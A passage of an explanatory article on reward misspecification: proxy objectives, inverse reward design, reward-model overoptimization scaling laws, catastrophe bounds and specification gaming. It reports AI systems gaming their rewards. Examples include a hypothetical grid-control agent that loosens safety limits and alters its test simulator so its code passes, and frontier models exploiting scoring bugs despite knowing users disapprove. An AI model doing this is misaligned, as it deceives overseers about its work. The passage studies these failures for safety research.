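| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes benefit everyone, since giving up a little diversity and well-being frees enough attention for much more revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh further gains in revenue and engagement, but the stated total keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same gain followed by loss whichever two of the four attributes they rewarded.

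They also prove that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If well-being were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue, so it would not have settled. The system does this without any goal of harming well-being.

In the table, the final loss is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. For any level of overall value, however low, optimising the incomplete objective will end below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, provided that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given value must be compact.) Three assumptions are together enough to meet this condition: the benefit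 from each attribute, per unit of resources, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows; each attribute adds separately to the total benefit and the total resources used; and raising an attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources. Where the general condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective for which the result does not hold.

The theorem is about attributes that the stated objective ignores completely. It does not cover a reward model trained on human comparisons, which may reflect nearly everything people care about, but with errors.

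The assumption that goals compete for resources is less certain. A vacuum robot that removes dust also improves the air for someone with asthma, even if its reward doesn't include air quality. The model excludes this kind of side benefit because, under its assumptions, making the air worse would always free resources for collecting more dust.

The harm also depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. If a system breaks a vase, the owner loses only the vase. For the loss to be enormous, something like human lives or political stability must be at stake, and the system must be powerful enough to affect it. Diminishing returns are a safer assumption, since most people want a bit of many things. Without them, an owner could always value another unit of revenue more than the well-being lost to get it, however rich he became, and would be happy for the system to continue.

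The assumption that optimisation never stops is the one that fails most often in practice. Training runs end, batteries run out and people switch systems off. A system that stops at the midpoint of the table achieves a total of 20, the highest possible. But to know when to stop, the designers would have to measure diversity and well-being, and they left well-being out of the objective because it was hard to measure.

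Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the stated score is a real gain. This is hard because the system would have to protect things nobody has listed. The other is to let people change the objective as the world changes, always rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources. At the start, those are revenue and engagement, which bring 0.5 each, compared with about 0.07 for the other two. At the midpoint, all four bring 0.1, and people should stop the system.

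This second remedy works only if the system wastes nothing. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react and must not prevent them from changing the objective.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the designer as a principal and the robot as an agent, economists' terms for a person who delegates a task and the person who carries it out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that in law and economics, the costs of delegation include the harm from conflicting goals and the expense of directing and monitoring the agent. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions to contracts to explain why conflicting goals are normal.

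A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but hardly any contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and writing down all the ones they do foresee would cost too much. They also leave out things that they could not prove to a court.

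Reward functions, like contracts, have gaps because designers overlook side effects, save on engineering time, or want things that no known method can teach a system to value. Sometimes designers leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more, just as businesses plan to renegotiate contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want designers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

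The best stated objective may reward a measurable result less than seems natural. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can be better for this reason. Similarly, designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers merge, so a smaller reward for speed may lead to better driving overall. In the social network example, designers who followed this reasoning would give revenue less weight because they could not measure well-being.

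Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a robot and its designer are in conflict as soon as the stated objective differs from the intended one, because the robot acts on the stated objective while the designer acts on the intended one. In principle, the two would have nothing to bargain over, since a robot gets its objective from its designer, whereas employees bring their own wants to the job.

Law and custom fill gaps in contracts between people, but not in a robot's reward function. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, though the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for each box has no such reason to avoid the vase and walks straight through it.

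Penalising the robot for every change it makes to the room would not solve this. The vase hardly matters if the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think robots will need a way to consult the norms of the people around them. This is more feasible than it was in 2018, because current language models can describe many such norms. But if the reward doesn't account for the vase, it still won't reinforce acting on those norms.

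### Reading the objective as evidence

If designers always leave something out, a system could treat the reward function as evidence of what they want instead of as a definition. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how to do this. Their example is an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass and wants it to stay off the grass. In one version of the experiment, her reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She does not think of lava. The method has five steps:

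1. The robot receives Alice's reward, along with a description of the environment she wrote it for.
2. It calculates how it would behave in that environment if it followed her reward.
3. It considers many possible true rewards and calculates how well this behaviour would satisfy each one.
4. It gives more probability to the true rewards that the behaviour would satisfy well, compared with what other stated rewards would have achieved.
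5. In a new environment, it chooses a route that does well even under the worst of the true rewards that remain plausible.

Step 4 relies on an assumption about Alice, which is that she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β (beta) represents how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each true reward:

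P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is how plausible that true reward was before the robot saw the one Alice wrote. The calculation takes a lot of computation, because the probabilities in the first formula have to add up to 1 over every reward Alice could have written, and the robot has to work out a new plan for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. In one, the robot samples a limited number of possible rewards. In the other, it treats its behaviour from step 2 as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning.

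There was no lava in the environment Alice had in mind, so her reward would have produced the same behaviour there whether lava was terrible, harmless or wonderful. Suppose the robot initially considers values of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing lava equally likely. They are still equally likely after step 4. The robot then meets a lava field, where going through is worth 1 plus the value of crossing lava, and going around is worth 0.6. Going through is worth 1 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would cross. In the worst case it is worth −9, so a robot that planned for the worst case would go around. The uncertainty from step 4 therefore protects the robot only if it plans cautiously in step 5.

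In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava with inverse reward design, but often entered it when it took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed in testing. One sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass, so the robot using inverse reward design cautiously headed for a square that both identified as the target.

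In a harder test, the robot received no lava signal and instead got 50 numbers describing each square. The method still kept the robot away from lava when Alice's reward was a simple formula fitted directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and could mistake it for the target. The classifier version is closer to practice, where a system has to recognise a new danger using categories chosen without that danger in mind.

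A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also miss unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer. Their method also requires a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers' mistakes are random. But the experts who fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm, or rated situations without considering how the ratings would add up, made systematic mistakes.

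Researchers still represent uncertainty about what the designer wants as a probability distribution. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this uncertainty entirely to a lack of time. It assumes that people could, in principle, specify their preferences given enough time, but that with almost no time they do not know which specification represents them. This assumption is more optimistic than the comparison with contracts, in which some circumstances are impossible to foresee or describe.

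Assistance games extend the idea from one written reward to a continuing interaction. In the original version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share the person's reward, which only the person knows. The robot has to learn the reward from what the person does and says, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Suppose the robot estimates that moving a vase is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the owner. Moving it without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking first and moving it only if the owner agrees is worth 5 on average, minus the inconvenience of the question.

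*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) places this approach in the same principal–agent tradition as incomplete contracts. The benefit of asking depends on the owner answering correctly and on the robot being uncertain about the right things. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) note in *Expectation Alignment* that the robot's estimate of the person's reward can be wrong or incomplete.

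### When designers misjudge the system

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer's reward works well in the environment she had in mind. Mechergui and Sreedharan mainly object that designers can be wrong about how a system will act even in that environment. They call a reward misspecified if it meets the designer's expectations in the world as she imagines it, but some policy that maximises it in the real world does not meet them.

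Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward can satisfy a person's expectations both in the world as the person imagines it and in the real one. They use an example in which a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has confused them, so any reward the supervisor would approve makes the robot press the wrong switch.

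The proof relies on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there, which is a good argument for specifying outcomes. But false beliefs also affect which outcomes people think to specify. A designer who believes that a robot cannot climb onto a table will not write a penalty for climbing it. If the robot can climb, and the table is on the shortest route, inverse reward design could make matters worse. The robot would calculate that the stated reward leads it over the table in the designer's own environment, and treat this as evidence that the designer approves.

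Mechergui and Sreedharan's method instead tries to reconstruct what the designer expected to see. It begins with the stated reward and a description of the environment as the designer imagines it. A state may be a goal if every best policy in that imagined environment would visit it, and may be forbidden if none would. The system then looks for a policy in the real environment that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If there is none, it asks the designer about particular states, such as whether it has to avoid a certain square, and tries again.

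They tested this on five kinds of grid with up to 144 squares, in which the designer was wrong about things like where the obstacles were or whether there was a moving walkway. The system asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes even on the largest. It never chose a policy that violated the designer's expectations, whereas a version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of them on average.

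That comparison mainly supports asking questions, because the rival method was a simplified one that could not ask any and skipped the probability calculation. The designer in these tests was also a program that always answered correctly, and the system received a complete description of the designer's beliefs about the environment, which real designers could rarely write down. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that systems could learn these beliefs from people, but a system can misinterpret beliefs just as it can misinterpret a reward.

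## What happens as the optimiser grows stronger

A badly stated objective can be harmless while the system pursuing it is too weak to exploit the mistake. A cleaning robot that has not discovered how to tip out its bin can earn points only by cleaning. How much harm a slightly wrong objective does therefore depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard the training process or the system searches for high scores. In a simulation, researchers can keep the objective fixed, increase the pressure and observe how the intended result changes.

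### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in four environments. Their agents drove some of the cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, the researchers wrote a true reward and at least one proxy. They trained agents on the proxies, scored them on the true reward, and repeated this with larger and larger neural networks. The proxies had three types of mistake:

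- Misweighting: the proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- Ontology: the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Scope: the proxy measures only part of the relevant area or period. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

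| Environment | The proxy's mistake | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the shift sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Replaces commuting time with average speed | Ontology | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | yes | yes |
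| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | no | no |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontology | no | no |
| Insulin | Replaces cost with health risk | Ontology | yes | no |

Larger networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single scope proxy. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible because a misweighted proxy still counts everything that matters, so it penalises each kind of harm to some extent.

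In one traffic case, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. Suppose 20 other cars are driving at 30 metres per second. If the agent's car merges at 20 metres per second and the others slow to 25, the average speed is about 24.8. If it stops on the ramp and never merges, the average is about 28.6. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop, which raised the average speed and left the car's passengers stuck.

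Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions. They treat optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. Training favours the highest-scoring policy it can find, so behaviour can change suddenly when a larger network lets it find a better-scoring one. Results from smaller networks gave little warning of this. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together would not have helped much either, because in most cases they did, even in agents that were gaming the proxy.

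Longer training and more precise control can also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did, after a period in which the proxy and true rewards both rose. In the traffic simulator, the true reward fell when the cars were controlled more precisely.

How to judge the insulin case depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a loss because they took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many doctors would count it as a success. The traffic cases are more convincing because almost no one wants a car to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

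These networks were tiny by current standards, and later tests with language models have had mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also finds a size threshold, though in only one training environment. In that environment, models visibly gamed the grader only once direct questions showed that they had begun to reason about what it would accept. But *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, finds that stronger models tend to game the tests less. Weak and strong models all did very well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones wrote software that came closer to meeting the full specification, though none met it completely.

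These results are compatible. A larger network in the traffic simulator learned about what people wanted only from the proxy, whereas a stronger language model is better both at finding loopholes and at working out what the specification's writer meant.

### The rise and fall of the true score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a team at OpenAI measured what happens as a language model is optimised more and more strongly against such a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then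 optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm in the usual RLHF penalty, ln(new probability / old probability). For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R followed these curves:

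best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the starting model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α describes how fast optimisation raises R at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy's size and the amount of data.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

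| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of six. Yet the proxy's score rises with each row, so someone watching only that score would not know when to stop.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero. At that point, d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gold score R is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.4, when d is about 2.7, and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4.

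The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher peaks. But a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one and did not exploit the proxy more. The team compared only two sizes, but the result counts against equating a bigger model with more optimisation pressure.

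If the proxy score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The team therefore attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, a failure called extremal Goodhart.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked one about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Averages over many prompts follow the curves much more neatly than single prompts do. The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model is itself a proxy for people, most of whom would probably prefer the sponge to the pothole. The curves leave out any harm from the mismatch between the gold model and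 people.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score, although a parabola in d fits about as well. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a similar pattern in practical training runs, where the reward keeps rising while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

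The OpenAI team could not find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), and the average gain from optimisation cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

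K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If K is smaller than the other term, some of the possible improvement goes unused, but once K is larger, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and the optimiser may exploit the proxy's errors. K should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data.

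Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the score by only about 40%. A formula with ln M fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both fitted far better than a straight line. The researchers used no human labels, and they only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. Reinforcement learning can produce new kinds of answer, on which a proxy may do worse.

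In the same mathematical model, the gain from more optimisation can level off without later declining. This happens if the proxy scores every answer at its true expected quality given the comparisons, because answers nobody compared then get an average score and the optimiser does not favour them. The decline occurs only if the proxy gives high scores to answers with little comparison data.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

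A chatbot that gives worse answers after too much training is a nuisance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a much more capable system to prevent a catastrophe.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each outcome, where an outcome is a whole future record. The system receives a fixed proxy for this reward, learns how its environment works, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare the result with two reference points.

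Contemporary value is the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as good as it was. Primordial value is the best average result of a very capable system that maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A robot controlled by such a system might rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images scored highest under its reward function. Marklund and colleagues consider settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

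Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would hardly ever get a code change accepted.

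Their main result also uses the attainability of an outcome. This is the probability that a capable system would succeed if it tried to bring about that particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Theorem 1 states that average performance can reach the safety threshold only if

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

The left side is how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, a is the highest attainability of any outcome, t is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

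A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose the possible outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which one, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome at the top of most groups. This requires a contingency plan with about a million entries. The expression in square brackets is the average number of bits per entry.

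If t is 0.5 and q is 0.01, that expression is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.33

With an attainability of one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.29 megabytes, roughly the text of a short book. A choice between two results conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million comparisons to supply this much. That is about eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, but a large company could collect that many.

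With an attainability of one in a trillion, the minimum is 2.33 trillion bits (about 291 gigabytes), which would take about 290 comparisons from every person alive. The bound depends far more on attainability than on q, which affects it only through a logarithm. Lowering q from 0.01 to one in a trillion multiplies the bound by about eight, while the same change in attainability would multiply it by ten billion. Marklund and colleagues say that describing one outcome might take terabytes, which they consider within reach. In their argument too, the total becomes prohibitive only because attainability is tiny.

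Whether it is tiny depends mainly on Theorem 1's assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws, which means that learning that one future is good tells us nothing about any other. This is clearly false for two futures of the grid that differ by one line in a log file. People, and the reward models trained on their choices, routinely generalise from one case to similar ones.

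Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The designer then only has to describe cells, and the attainability in the formula becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a given cell. How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cell tend to be attainable together. Suppose each outcome has an attainability of one in a trillion and each cell contains a million outcomes. If the outcomes are attainable independently of one another, a cell's attainability is about one in a million, and the bound falls from 2.33 trillion bits to 2.33 million. If the outcomes in a cell are always attainable together or not at all, the bound does not fall. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be closer to the second, because similar outcomes should be about equally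 easy to reach.

But the formula uses the most attainable cell, so a single cell that is nearly always within reach makes the bound trivial. For a household robot, this cell could contain every future in which the robot stays in its dock and the house remains much as it was. If people value these futures about equally, a is close to 1 and the minimum drops to about 2.33 bits. The theorem would then give no reason to think the robot unsafe, though this would not prove it safe. The argument is weaker for a grid, whose future depends heavily on weather, demand and accidents even if the agent does nothing, so a similar cell would contain futures of very different value.

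The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable. But people evolved in the world where these systems will operate. For example, they need oxygen, and the air contains it. They have also spent thousands of years adapting the world to their wishes. A system could treat the present state of the world as evidence of what people want, but the one in the theorem maximises a reward fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues point out that many real systems do not maximise a fixed reward, since developers stop training them and deploy them without an explicit objective.

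The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about giving a fixed objective to an extremely capable optimiser in a world where no broadly safe result is reliably achievable. It is not evidence that current systems are close to causing a catastrophe.

### Measuring how bad a result is

The March definition of catastrophe depends on how badly a capable system with an unrelated goal would leave the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), by the same researchers, calls this a problem because the outcome can vary between environments, and proposes two new reference points.

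Baseline value, B, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value, O, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and whose probabilities the shortest possible computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic (η is the Greek letter eta) if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B

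so η is the fraction of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value.

One example is a 48-by-48 grid with one square that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. When an AI system becomes available, people have already moved fairly close to the good square, and they would continue towards it without the system. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieves 7.7 has caused only about 1% of the full drop from 7.8 to 0, which is damage comparable to breaking a vase. One that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained or would have gained.

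A second example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. If a player has spent years building a city, a random arrangement of blocks would be a catastrophe, but not the worst possible result. For a player terrified of spiders, the worst might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings, which only a malicious system would be likely to build. Orthogonal value is meant for systems that are indifferent to people, and the older practice of measuring from the worst case does not distinguish them from malicious ones.

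This definition improves on the earlier one because it drops an assumption about what optimisers do. If somebody shows that a system with a bad objective would reduce the world to its orthogonal value, that will be a discovery about the system and not a consequence of the wording. Unlike the earlier definition, however, this one depends on the programming language, since the shortest program in one language may not be the shortest in another. The researchers argue informally that this makes little difference in common languages. Someone still has to decide which η is unacceptable.

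### Holding the optimiser back

If too much pressure is harmful, designers can limit it. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can do more than avoid harm. In their Theorem 3, the system chooses its policy to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the base policy

where the base policy is a random choice among the best uninformed policies and λ (lambda) sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure give a better average result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It proves that a suitable level exists but gives no method for finding it.

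RLHF uses the same kind of penalty, with the starting language model as the base policy. In the OpenAI team's experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

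The penalty also discourages good answers as much as equally unlikely bad ones. With a weight of 0.1, always giving an answer that the base policy would give once in a thousand times incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.7 points, whether the answer is a brilliant proof or dangerous advice. A small, targeted change can also have large effects but incur little penalty. If an agent writes a thousand lines of code as the base policy would, except for one changed safety limit, the penalty applies only to that change.

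Pan and colleagues' results give another reason not to rely on distance alone. They tested whether automated detectors could identify bad policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. When comparing pairs of good and bad policies, one detector gave the bad policy the higher anomaly score 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the COVID task. Guessing would get 50%. Every detector they reported in detail came close to guessing, or did worse, on at least one task.

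Early stopping is simpler, because designers end training before the proxy's errors make the results worse. DeepSeek did something similar when it used preference scores only in the last 400 training steps. But as in the social network example, designers can choose the right moment only if they can measure the intended result. Stopping too soon loses some of the benefit, such as a quarter of the possible gain when stopping at a d of 1 in the best-of-n table. And when behaviour changes suddenly, as in the traffic simulator, the measurements may show no problem until the change happens.

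A more selective approach is to trust the proxy less where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward where several value estimates disagree or where human ratings vary. This cut specification gaming by up to 93.6% in small simulated tests with artificial raters. The method assumes that larger errors come with greater uncertainty, but raters who cannot see that a robot is pressing too hard may all be confident and wrong.

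Designers can also replace the proxy before it fails. They can divide training into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each round. The OpenAI team's formula predicts that this would increase the gold score by βd ln k. With the earlier values for reinforcement learning and a d of 2.7, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score from about 1.4 to about 2.3. The team derived this prediction but did not test it. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which requires people to judge the later answers as reliably as the earlier ones.

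## Specification gaming and how it is measured

Outside simulations like those of Pan and colleagues, people seldom have a written true reward to compare with a system's score, so they have to look at what the system did and judge whether they wanted it.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome, which a hackable reward makes possible. The best-known case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company's researchers trained it on CoastRunners, a computer game in which most people try to finish a race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each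 time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The OpenAI researchers used the game's existing score as the reward. The game's designers had made that score for people, who mostly want to win the race whether or not the score rewards it.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes another example, a project that trained a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. The agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, so that the bottom face pointed upwards. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both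 conditions are easy to miss before seeing the flipped brick.

### Errors, surprises and broken rules

Gaming combines a high score with a poor result. The cleaning robot can also fail, or surprise its owner, in other ways:

| What the robot does | Dirt collected | Result | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck under the sofa | little | dirty floor | error |
| Tips out its bin and collects the dirt again | a lot | dirty floor | specification gaming |
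| Takes a faster route that nobody had thought of | a lot | clean floor | welcome surprise |
| Cleans the bedroom after its owner told it to stay out | a lot | clean floor, annoyed owner | broken rule |

The same kind of search that produces gaming can also produce welcome surprises. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished Go experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick on one spectrum, and write that they have no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. This is not much of a problem in Go, where the intended outcome is to win and the rules determine who won. Telling them apart is harder when people have not decided what they want. If a robot vacuums at three in the morning, when nobody is in the way, its owners could find that clever or annoying.

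Whether exploiting a loophole is a problem also depends on the objective's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if researchers use a game only to test how well an algorithm maximises a score, exploiting a loophole is a good sign.

Rule-breaking matters more for language models than for the boat, because people give these models written instructions as well as a grader. An agent can satisfy the grader while breaking an instruction. It can also game the grader without breaking any instruction, as the boat did, or break an instruction and gain nothing. It is usually easier to show that an agent broke a rule than that it gamed the grader, because the rule is written down and nobody has to guess what its author intended.

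A system can game its specification without knowing that it is doing anything wrong. The boat agent had no concept of a race, but language models often do have the relevant information. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked, so a simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their behavior.

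### Krakovna's collection

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, announced a collection of such cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She merged several existing lists and invited people to submit more examples. By April 2020 the collection had about 60 examples, which show that gaming happens with hand-written rewards, with rewards learned from human judgements, and in simulators with bugs.

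Krakovna's collection cannot show how often specification gaming happens. Sixty cases would suggest that gaming is common if they came from a hundred training runs and rare if they came from a million, but nobody counted the runs. People do not submit successes, such as robots that learned to stack bricks properly. The list also leaves out cases that nobody noticed and borderline cases, because Krakovna wanted behaviour that was clearly a hack. The list could grow because gaming is becoming more common or because more people are looking for it.

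### An ambiguous instruction

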